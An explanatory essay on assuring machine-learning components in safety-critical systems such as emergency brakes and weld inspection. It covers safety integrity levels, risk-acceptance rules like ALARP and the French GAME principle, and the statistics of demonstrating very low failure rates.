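# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: accepting more risk, prohibition, or new assurance methods

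## Why machine learning does not fit established safety engineering

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure or kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, reactor shutdown systems, railway signals and hospital ventilators. Over several decades, their engineers have settled on a common procedure. They list the ways the system could hurt someone, write requirements that guard against each one, and collect evidence that the finished system meets the requirements. This has worked very well in civil aviation. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who flew on a commercial jet every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

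That figure appears in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee's study of how using machine learning in such systems affects the procedure. A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Manufacturers want such components because they can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, above all recognising objects in camera images. But the established procedure relies on several assumptions that do not hold for machine learning.

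### Risk, integrity levels and the safety case

The committee defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the expected frequency of a harm with its severity, so both a rare reactor meltdown and an everyday car crash count as risks. No system has zero risk. Engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level a society accepts from a given kind of system in a given context. This level differs between a passenger jet and the same aircraft in military service. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures.

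Each protective measure needs a reliability target. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, expresses this target as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level limits dangerous failures, measured as a probability per use for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and as a rate per hour for functions that work continuously.

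| Level | Dangerous failures per use (occasional functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous functions) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a pressure tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and society tolerates one burst in 50,000 years. The protective function must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on at most one use in 5,000, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 3. Carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which rise from A to D, and aircraft manufacturers use development assurance levels, which rise from E to A.

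Software is hard to assess by failure rate, because a program does not wear out and engineers cannot look up its rate as they can for a valve. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reduce the approach of ISO 26262, the car safety standard, to the principle that enough rigour in development brings the residual risk from software failure down to an acceptable level. The standard requires more rigour at higher Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). Engineers who follow it concentrate on how they built the program and do not set out to measure its error rate. For a neural network, they can easily measure an error rate, but it is hard to define what rigorous development would involve.

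Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Engineers commonly present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use and environment.

### From hazard to release

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how the procedure works. It presents the complete safety case for SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that stops a car when a pedestrian is in its way. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real car.

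Safety work begins with hazard analysis. At a workshop, the SMIRK team identified two hazards. The braking system might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They judged each hazard's severity and controllability, meaning the driver's chance of averting the harm. Failing to brake for a pedestrian has very high severity, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

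The engineers derive a top-level safety requirement from the hazards. For SMIRK, the requirement is that the car shall brake automatically if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Under ISO 26262, the requirement inherits an ASIL from its hazard. Engineers then refine it step by step into functional, technical, hardware and software requirements, which inherit the same level.

Design and checking follow the V-model. Its left arm goes from requirements to code, and its right arm goes through tests of single units, assembled parts and finally the whole system. Verification checks that the team built the system to its specification, while validation checks that the specification described the right system. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods for this work, from coding guidelines to measures of test coverage, and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.

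Civil aviation is stricter. Under DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, developers trace every refinement back to the original requirements. For the most critical software, tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision. Programmers also avoid convenient techniques such as recursion, in which a routine calls itself, because they make it hard to bound a program's memory use and running time.

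The last step before release is a judgement by someone other than the designers, though its form varies by industry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from French aerospace, rail and car companies, describes independent safety assessors on the railways and a full certification regime for aircraft. Car equipment needs no such certificate, and manufacturers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily. After release, engineers keep monitoring the system and repeat the analysis when they change it.

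ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. An automatic brake can also be dangerous when everything works as designed, for instance when low sun blinds its camera. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers this gap. Its users classify driving scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. They test the known unsafe ones, search for unknown ones, change the design where necessary, and repeat until they estimate that the remaining risk is small enough. Delseny and colleagues observe that this process tolerates the performance limits of machine learning and is meant to manage them. Newer documents, among them ISO/PAS 8800:2024, cover machine learning directly. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026) compares ISO/PAS 8800 with the older car standards.

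### How the brake finds a pedestrian

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. The radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary program code calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network processes the camera image where the radar found the object. It returns boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. A second learned model and a few hand-written rules then reject inputs that look unlike anything in the training data. If a detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

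The developers trained the network without writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. They collected images, marked the pedestrians in them, and ran an algorithm that adjusted the network's millions of numerical parameters to reduce the total error on those images. Then they froze the parameters. The total error seldom reaches zero, and even zero error on the training images would not guarantee that the network handles the next image from the road correctly.

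The team also fixed an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Within these limits, the network must identify pedestrians up to 80 metres away with 93 per cent accuracy and miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres. The 80-metre range fits the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds.

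### Where the procedure breaks down

In *Safe AI*, a white paper from two German research institutes, Rueß and Burton (2022) use an emergency brake of this kind to explain why the procedure fails. They argue that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before operation starts. They call their own text sketchy and speculative in places, so it needs checking against the later and more thorough National Academies study, which agrees with it on most points.

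These researchers agree most fully about the problem of specification. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA, describes a usable specification as a condition ψ on the starting state and a condition φ on the result, such that whenever ψ holds and the system runs, it ends in a state where φ holds. A tester can then recognise any violation of φ as an error. Rueß and Burton can write a similar specification for an emergency braking system as a whole, EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is a set of known safe states and the formula means that emergency braking never takes the car out of that set. But the car must first know what state it is in, which requires the network to recognise a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for that task would be, since people grasp such categories partly through examples and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions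 captures them.

Training data cannot fill the gap. In a later chapter, the National Academies committee accepts that the data is a learned component's only specification, but adds that it will always be incomplete because nobody can photograph every possible scene. SMIRK's requirements show the effect. The top-level requirement uses the phrase "if and only if". At the next level, the network must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios". The testable requirement replaces "all" with 93 per cent. Borg and colleagues took that number from an example in published guidance and then confirmed it in tests, rather than deriving it from a tolerable rate of injury.

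Neural networks also lack the traceability of conventional software, where an assessor can identify which requirement a line of code serves. A network's parameters jointly serve all its requirements, so an assessor can't match individual parameters to particular requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites a finding from European work on certifying neural networks that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical. In a research plan, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, judges that low-level traceability and repeatable testing are neither appropriate nor feasible for many AI technologies.

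Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still apply if a component had no specification, or if nobody could interpret its implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods no longer apply, for both verification and testing. With a specification but an uninterpretable implementation, the weighted share that still applies is 97 per cent for testing and 26 per cent for verification. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as applicable. They also treat the two problems separately, although a pedestrian-detection network has both.

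A neural network's behaviour is hard to predict because it can respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. The National Academies committee shows a photograph of a school bus that the image classifier AlexNet labelled an ostrich after a change too slight for the human eye to see. Another system told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Passing a test on one image is therefore little evidence about the next. The usual remedy is to choose test inputs that activate every neuron, but Goodloe finds that this is easy to do and means very little. Rueß and Burton instead blame non-determinism for the loss of testability. That fits a language model that picks its words partly at random, but a frozen pedestrian detector in principle gives the same output for the same image every time. Their example of untestable software is a NASA study of a car's acceleration control, where the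 fault lay in the timing of ordinary program code, not in a neural network.

The committee also contrasts the 5 per cent error rate it considers excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that current validation techniques let critical subsystems reach. It considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. But the first figure is the share of images labelled wrongly, and the second is the rate of dangerous failures, normally per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a single wrong label among them may do no harm. The risk depends on whether misses occur together. If SMIRK missed a pedestrian in 7 per cent of images and each miss were independent, five misses in a row would have a probability of 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million, and a brake that failed only in that event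 would do better than SIL 4 requires. Real misses are not independent, because a pedestrian in an odd coat wears the same coat in every frame. The network's error rate therefore does not establish whether the brake's failure rate is high or low.

The procedure also assumes a closed operating environment that engineers have fully described, but streets are an open environment. Rueß and Burton recall a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that came from a rare combination of a truck's white color, its height, its angle to the car, and a brightly lit sky. The National Academies committee is, if anything, more pessimistic. It expects a system in an open world to meet new kinds of objects even inside its operational design domain. It wants such systems to detect novelty, but concedes that novelty detectors are imperfect and rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. A learned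 component that tells a car whether it has left its domain will also sometimes be wrong.

The lack of a human fallback is the weakest argument that machine learning does not fit established safety engineering. Rueß and Burton say that an emergency brake must act without human intervention because it has less time than a person needs to react. That is true of ghost braking, but Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. Anti-lock brakes and reactor shutdown systems, which use no machine learning, have acted faster than their operators for decades. The National Academies committee does not count the loss of a human fallback among the properties that make machine learning difficult, and it discusses people as a source of harm as well as a protection against it.

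### Difficulties of the task and difficulties of the technique

These failures have two origins, which Rueß and Burton rightly insist on separating. Some come from the task itself. If a programmer somehow wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, in perfectly traceable code, there would still be no complete definition of a pedestrian, unforeseen scenes would still occur on the street, and the driver would have no more time to react. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) likewise names both the open context of automated driving and the use of AI as sources of uncertainty in its assurance.

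Other difficulties come from machine learning itself and arise even in well-defined tasks. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft which way to turn, or whether to climb or descend. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can state what a correct answer is and test a learned version against it. But the learned version is still opaque, and its behaviour still depends on its training data.

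Part of the technical difficulty comes from what training rewards. In the National Academies' *making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, Thomas Dietterich, one of the experts behind the study, says that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy and safety engineers about the worst case. An algorithm that lowers the average error will readily trade accuracy on rare scenes for accuracy on common ones, and the rare scenes may be the ones in which people die. George Pappas, another of the study's experts, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the safety they need, while machine-learning researchers aim for models that generalise.

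The two kinds of difficulty tend to occur together, since engineers use machine learning mainly for tasks they cannot specify. The difficulties still need different remedies, because better methods for analysing networks do not help a system handle unforeseen scenes, and a quieter road does not make a network's parameters easier to interpret.

### Three responses

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls how to verify and validate learned components in safety-critical use an open question. Engineers and regulators can accept more risk, keep machine learning out, or find new methods of assurance. Writers on the subject seldom discuss these three options together. Rueß and Burton come closest. Their list includes restricting what the AI may do, adding a conventional safe channel, and returning to conventional control altogether, but not accepting more risk, and they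 go on to argue for a new framework. The National Academies committee touches on all three options in different places but never presents them as alternatives to choose between.

Accepting more risk means putting a learned component into service even though its residual risk is higher, or less well known, than engineers would allow in a conventional component. The committee observes that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than air passengers do now, and that setting the tolerable level of risk too low can hold back innovation. Delseny and colleagues write that machine learning has so far been used only in systems where people considered the benefits worth the added risk.

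Prohibition means keeping machine learning out of safety functions, either everywhere or above some level of criticality. The European railway software standard EN 50128 comes close to prohibition. It does not recommend artificial intelligence above SIL 0, the grade below the four in the table. The National Academies committee reports that some other safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. Under a partial prohibition, engineers keep the network but take it off the safety-critical path. A conventionally built run-time monitor checks the network's outputs and switches to a safe fallback when the system is about to break a limit.

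New assurance methods would keep the existing safety target but change the kind of evidence engineers use to show that a system meets it. Rueß and Burton propose measuring the uncertainty in every part of the system and managing it through safety cases. The National Academies committee wants developers to specify training data scenario by scenario, with stricter accuracy requirements where errors do more harm, and to build components that report the uncertainty of their outputs. Goodloe would start with systems such as ACAS Xu, for which engineers can already write a specification, and leave perception to basic research for now.

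## What acceptable risk means and what it would mean to raise it

Judging whether a learned component is too risky requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Regulators have several rules for this, and countries and industries favour different ones. The same emergency brake can be acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under another. "Accepting more risk" can also mean at least four different changes.

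### Rules for setting tolerable risk

The main British rule is ALARP: whoever creates a risk must make it as low as reasonably practicable. Its legal meaning comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner had to shore up an underground roadway. The Court of Appeal ruled that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may do without a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, expresses this as a ratio in its guidance for inspectors. A company may leave out a measure only if

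C / B > d

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it would prevent, and d is a "proportion factor". HSE has no formula for d, but it wants the factor to rise with the risk. A company cannot plead that it is too poor to pay. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of lecture slides, give a factor of 10 for risks near the upper limit. They also report that analysts commonly value a prevented death at between 1 and 15 million US dollars.

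HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) adds upper and lower limits, expressed as a person's chance of dying in a given year. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever its benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for more to be done about it. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable if it is ALARP. HSE sets a separate limit for major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 or more people should not be expected more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE calls all these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, even construction workers had an annual risk of death of only about 1 in 21,000.

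France requires the risk of a new railway or other guided transport system to be "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system, in Haugen and Rausand's translation. The French abbreviation for the rule is GAMAB, or GAME in the newer wording, "at least equivalent". The rule now also covers automated road transport. As the French ecology ministry gives it, the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must at least equal the existing level or that of comparable systems. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) gives operators a method for demonstrating this. US regulators apply a similar test to new medical devices, which must be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

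Germany has used a rule called minimum endogenous mortality for transport systems. It starts from the rate of death from technology, broadly defined to include work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. Under the rule, a new transport system may add at most 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, a twentieth of that rate.

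The rule most specific to automated driving is the positive risk balance. Under ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report, automated vehicles should cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers do. This human benchmark is convenient when a learned component does something no earlier machine could do. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) see a general trend towards human benchmarks for systems of this kind.

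Using a human benchmark still requires choosing which drivers to compare against. An average over all crashes includes those of drunk and exhausted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation sought views on draft principles for applying that standard. The principles are based on how such drivers behave, under headings such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, so a manufacturer cannot show that it meets them by counting crashes alone.

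### The rules applied to an emergency brake

An example with invented figures helps show how these rules differ. Suppose a country has 50 million people and 30 million cars, and its drivers kill 400 pedestrians a year. Manufacturers fit every car with a learned emergency brake. Pedestrian deaths fall to 250 a year, but ghost braking kills 100 car occupants in rear-end collisions, for a total of 350 deaths. An older radar brake with no learned component would have left 290 pedestrian deaths and caused 10 deaths from ghost braking, for a total of 300.

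| Rule | Comparison | Result for the learned brake |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 350 deaths against 400 with drivers alone | Passes |
| French rule | 350 deaths against 400, or against 300 with the radar brake | Depends on which system counts as the existing one |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Ghost braking adds 2 deaths per million people; the limit is 10 | Passes |
| HSE limits and ALARP | 2 deaths per million people is in the tolerable region | Passes only if no further measure is reasonably practicable |

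The German rule is the most lenient here. It would permit 500 deaths a year from ghost braking in this country, although the brake saves only 150 pedestrians. It limits the risk a new system adds without counting the risk it prevents, so it could permit a brake that kills more people than it saves. The result also depends on whose risk the regulator examines. A taxi driver who spends ten times as long on the road as the average person would face a risk of 20 in a million from ghost braking, twice the German limit. HSE's guidance recommends assessing the risk to a hypothetical person of this kind, such as the one most exposed to the hazard.

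ALARP can require more than the other rules even when the risk is already low. Suppose a second sensor would prevent 60 of the 100 ghost-braking deaths at a cost of $600 million a year, or $20 per car. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, the benefit is $300 million and the ratio of cost to benefit is 2. An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject the sensor. Under ALARP, the manufacturers must fit it unless they can argue that a ratio of 2 is grossly disproportionate. They would have a fair case, since the risk is near the bottom of the tolerable region. A positive risk balance wouldn't require them to consider the sensor at all, because the brake already does better than drivers alone.

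ALARP also has a weakness that matters for machine learning, because the best that developers can reasonably do may still be unsafe. If the best available traffic-sign recogniser misreads one stop sign in 200, a car that relies on it will regularly drive through stop signs, even if its developers have taken every practicable measure. A fixed target, by contrast, gives developers who meet it no reason to make further improvements, even cheap ones.

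One remedy is to require both a fixed limit on the component's failure rate and every safety measure that is worth its cost, with a separate argument for each in the safety case. The developers show that the failure rate is below the limit, at a stated level of confidence. They also go through each stage of development, from collecting data to monitoring in service, and show that they took every such measure. Whichever requirement is harder to meet determines how much work they must do. If meeting the fixed limit would cost more than is reasonably practicable, they have to ask whether the product is worth building.

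### Weighing a model against existing practice

Current practice carries risk too, so keeping a model out does not bring the risk to zero. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, build a method around this point. Three of the five researchers have positions at HSE. They define the risk of using a model m as its expected cost:

R(m) = Σ Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

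The sum runs over every true state s, such as a cracked weld, and every output o, such as "no anomaly". I(s, o) is the loss from getting that output in that state, and benefits count as negative losses. An engineer calculates R for each option, including existing practice, and chooses the one with the lowest R.

Di Francesco and colleagues use the example of inspecting welds in X-ray images. They trained a neural network to sort images into four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not go deep enough. They tested it on 246 images. A human inspection costs £350 per image, and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. Most failures are leaks costing about £50,000, but about a quarter are major, such as ruptures, and cost far more. They compared an inspector, the network alone, and a hybrid in which an inspector checks every weld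 that the network labels as cracked or lacking penetration.

For a sound weld, the expected cost is £350 with the inspector, £93 with the network and £44 with the hybrid. For a cracked weld, including the repair, it is £1,350, £3,156 and £3,441 respectively. The inspector is cheapest for every type of defect because a missed defect costs so much. Which option is cheapest for a whole project depends on the share of its welds that are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound.

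For lack of penetration, the network's disadvantage comes almost entirely from a shortage of evidence. It classified all 60 test images of this defect correctly, yet its estimated cost is £4,502 per weld, against £3,350 for the inspector. The researchers started by treating all four outputs as equally likely, then updated that assumption with the test results. Sixty correct answers reduce the estimated chance that the network passes such a weld as sound only to 1 in 64. With an average failure cost of about £97,500, that chance adds about £1,500 per weld. On the same figures, the network would be cheaper than the inspector if it passed fewer than about 1 in 270 of these welds as sound, but 60 images are too few to show that it does.

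The researchers also calculate that, for 100 images with this defect, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would save up to £5,107, so a test that costs more than that is not worth running. They propose that model risk is ALARP once further checking costs more than it saves. This is a weaker standard than the one in HSE's guidance, which lets a company stop only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

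The example also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. The researchers call this unrealistic and chose it as the hardest test for the network. But the method is meant to count the errors of existing practice, and this assumption sets them to zero. A realistic error rate would favour the network. Expected cost also has no built-in upper limit. HSE makes this objection to purely cost-based rules in general, which is why it combines ALARP with fixed limits.

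### Four meanings of accepting more risk

Raising acceptable risk most plainly means permitting a higher rate of harm. Regulators already allow this in some circumstances. HSE accepts that an old plant may keep a higher residual risk than a similar new one, because adding safety equipment to an existing plant costs more than including it in the design. For the emergency brake, a higher rate would mean permitting, say, 200 ghost-braking deaths a year instead of 100.

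A regulator can also keep the permitted rate the same but accept weaker evidence that a system meets it. Suppose a company requires its weld inspection network to miss fewer than 1 in 270 defects but accepts 60 correct answers as proof. The company is then more likely to use a network that fails its standard. This concession is easy to overlook because the published number stays the same. The next section covers how much evidence is needed to show that a system meets a given rate.

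The total harm can also stay the same but fall on different people. If the brake saved 100 pedestrians and killed 100 car occupants, the number of deaths would not change. Haugen and Rausand point out that the word "globally" in the French rule allows this, since the rule takes no account of how a system distributes its risk. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, similarly notes that aggregate figures comparing automated vehicles with human drivers can mask important differences.

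HSE's guidance on transferred risk is stricter. If a factory installs a fan that blows fumes from the workshop into the street, the added risk to the public counts against the benefit to the workers. If a safety measure creates a different hazard, the company must reduce that hazard separately, and must drop the measure if the new risk, once properly controlled, is still greater than the one it was meant to prevent. Ghost braking is a different hazard from hitting a pedestrian, so a manufacturer could not excuse it simply by pointing to the pedestrians its system had saved.

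Finally, a regulator can temporarily accept more risk during trials. The National Academies committee notes that tolerable risk typically changes with the stage of a new system's development. Britain started a pilot programme for self-driving vehicles in 2026. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence from real operations under controlled conditions.

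A trial can be tolerable because it exposes few people. If each car in the invented country is driven 300 hours a year, ghost braking kills about one person per 90 million hours of driving. A prototype ten times as dangerous, fitted to 1,000 cars, would cause about one death in 30 years. Each person in those cars still faces ten times the usual risk. The allowance for this extra risk is temporary only if someone has set a date or a result that ends it.

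These changes raise different objections. Someone who opposes a higher death rate may not object to a small trial, and a regulator who would never raise a published limit may still accept weaker evidence that it has been met.

### How safe the public wants automated vehicles to be

Tolerable risk is by definition what a society accepts, so public opinion ought to matter in setting it. Dong and colleagues cite studies whose targets for self-driving cars range from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times as safe, on measures such as deaths per mile. In the invented country, those targets would mean between 400 and 4 pedestrian deaths a year.

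The British Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* used deliberative research, which is designed to help people engage with an issue, to explore what the public thinks of the government's "careful and competent" standard. The standard is demanding but familiar, because courts already judge human drivers by it. It does not translate directly into a multiple of average human safety.

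People disagree about whether such preferences should bind a regulator. The case for it has a long history in Britain. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE records his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE later adopted much of this view in its policy. It treats a risk as intolerable if society will not accept it, even when experts consider the precautions adequate.

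In 1993, for example, four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay. Adventure sports had a low historical death rate, and Britain normally required licences only for far more dangerous work, such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. The public still wanted licences for companies offering these sports to young people, and the government introduced them in 1996.

Basing the threshold on public opinion also has drawbacks. Haugen and Rausand list several things that affect how much risk people accept, including whether they are in control, as a driver is but a passenger isn't, and how long ago the last accident happened. A threshold that followed opinion exactly would tighten after every widely reported crash, even if the danger had not changed. A very strict threshold can also lead to more deaths if it keeps out a system that is safer than human drivers, which is an argument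 for accepting more risk.

HSE's practice suggests a compromise in which public preferences affect the rules, but each manufacturer doesn't have to guess at them. HSE looks for society's view in democratic and regulatory processes, which are slower and more considered than an opinion poll. When a company judges what is reasonably practicable, HSE expects it to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but to consider other public concerns only where regulations or official guidance call for it.

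### The missing number in AI law

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that lawmakers have not decided how much risk is acceptable for AI. They examined the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and China's rules, all of which depend on judging a system's risk before anyone uses it. According to Levy and Perl, none gives a figure for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking whether a system meets one. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies largely govern themselves.

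Levy and Perl want a public authority to set a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations over which it applies before any testing begins. They insist that engineering alone cannot determine either. They compare this to setting speed limits, which do not make every driver safe but reflect how many accidents a society will tolerate for the sake of mobility. Once the authority publishes δ, a statistical test can show whether a system passes.

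They illustrate the idea with an emergency brake and borrow their limit from aviation, 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. The regulator and the developer divide this budget among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | condition i) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is how often the brake meets condition i, so a rare condition can have a higher failure probability than a common one.

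The complaint is fair, but a missing number is less unusual than Levy and Perl suggest. HSE writes that explicit limits are often unnecessary because laws, guidance and established good practice already imply what is acceptable. For example, a machine guard must be in place, and nobody calculates the risk of leaving it off. Britain's "careful and competent" standard has no number either. This approach works where an industry has long experience of a hazard, but HSE concedes that good practice may not exist for new or little-studied hazards. Learned components fall into that category, so the lack of a number matters more for them than for machine guards.

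Choosing the number would still be hard. Cars in the invented country drive 9 billion hours a year, so aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow nine brake failures a year. The learned brake far exceeds that limit because ghost braking alone causes 100 deaths, even though the brake cuts total deaths from 400 to 350. A legislator who adopted the aviation limit would therefore ban a brake that a positive risk balance would allow.

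## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Once a regulator has set a limit on a system's failure rate, the manufacturer must show that the system stays within it. A brake's failure rate depends on the brake and the roads, so the brake can meet the limit even when people have collected too little evidence to show that it does.

### Counting trials without a failure

The simplest evidence is a run of trials in which nothing goes wrong. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester sets p to the highest failure probability that the limit allows, then chooses n so that a system this bad would have only a small chance, 1 − C, of passing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

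n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

where C is the confidence level. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials. To show that the weld-inspection network from the previous section passes fewer than 1 in 270 defects as sound, the tester would need about 800 images without a mistake. Its 60 correct answers support only a claim of fewer than 1 in 20.

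*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) puts the strictest automotive safety level, ASIL D, at roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and gives some types of unwanted braking as examples of what it covers. A learned emergency brake held to that level could activate dangerously at most once in 100 million hours, and demonstrating this takes about 300 million failure-free hours. Ten thousand test cars, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to accumulate that many.

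| Limit on dangerous activations | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 4 months | 18 months | 2.3 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 3.5 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 35 years | 150 years | 230 years |

Loosening the limit tenfold cuts the test from 15 years to 18 months. This is tempting because it changes only the claim about the brake, not the brake itself. A manufacturer could also keep the limit and stop after 18 months, but its confidence would be only 26 per cent. Kalra and Paddock report in *Driving to Safety*, their 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components.

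A safe system can also fail a test that allows no failures. A brake that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 million hours without a dangerous activation. If one activation occurs, the tester needs about 470 million hours in total, or nearly 24 years, to support the same claim.

The formula also requires independent trials. Consecutive camera images are not independent, so a million frames from a hundred encounters are closer to a hundred trials than to a million.

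### The earlier dispute over ordinary software

Engineers argued about the same problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers were giving computers control of flight. Aviation authorities wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long a test of such a system would take. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. A tester who ran 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

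Butler and Finelli then examined whether redundancy could avoid the problem. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But engineers can't assume independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

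Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one reason why different versions of a program may not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version suggests that the input is difficult and another version may fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to two neural networks that both have to detect a pedestrian in fog.

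Testing directly for joint failures brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently. The system would then look several hundred times more reliable than it is.

Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that a good development record could replace testing. If all n products made with a company's method have been ultra-reliable, and nothing else is known about the method, they put the chance that the next product will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test helps, but they expected the gain to be modest.

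Both papers considered what to do when nobody can show that software meets its reliability target. Butler and Finelli liked neither of the two options they saw, which were to lower the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up measuring reliability by experiment. The aviation industry had already chosen the second. Its software guidelines set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods of estimating them were not trustworthy enough, so assessors judged how developers had worked instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this left a very strict requirement in place while certifying software by a method that could not show the requirement had been met.

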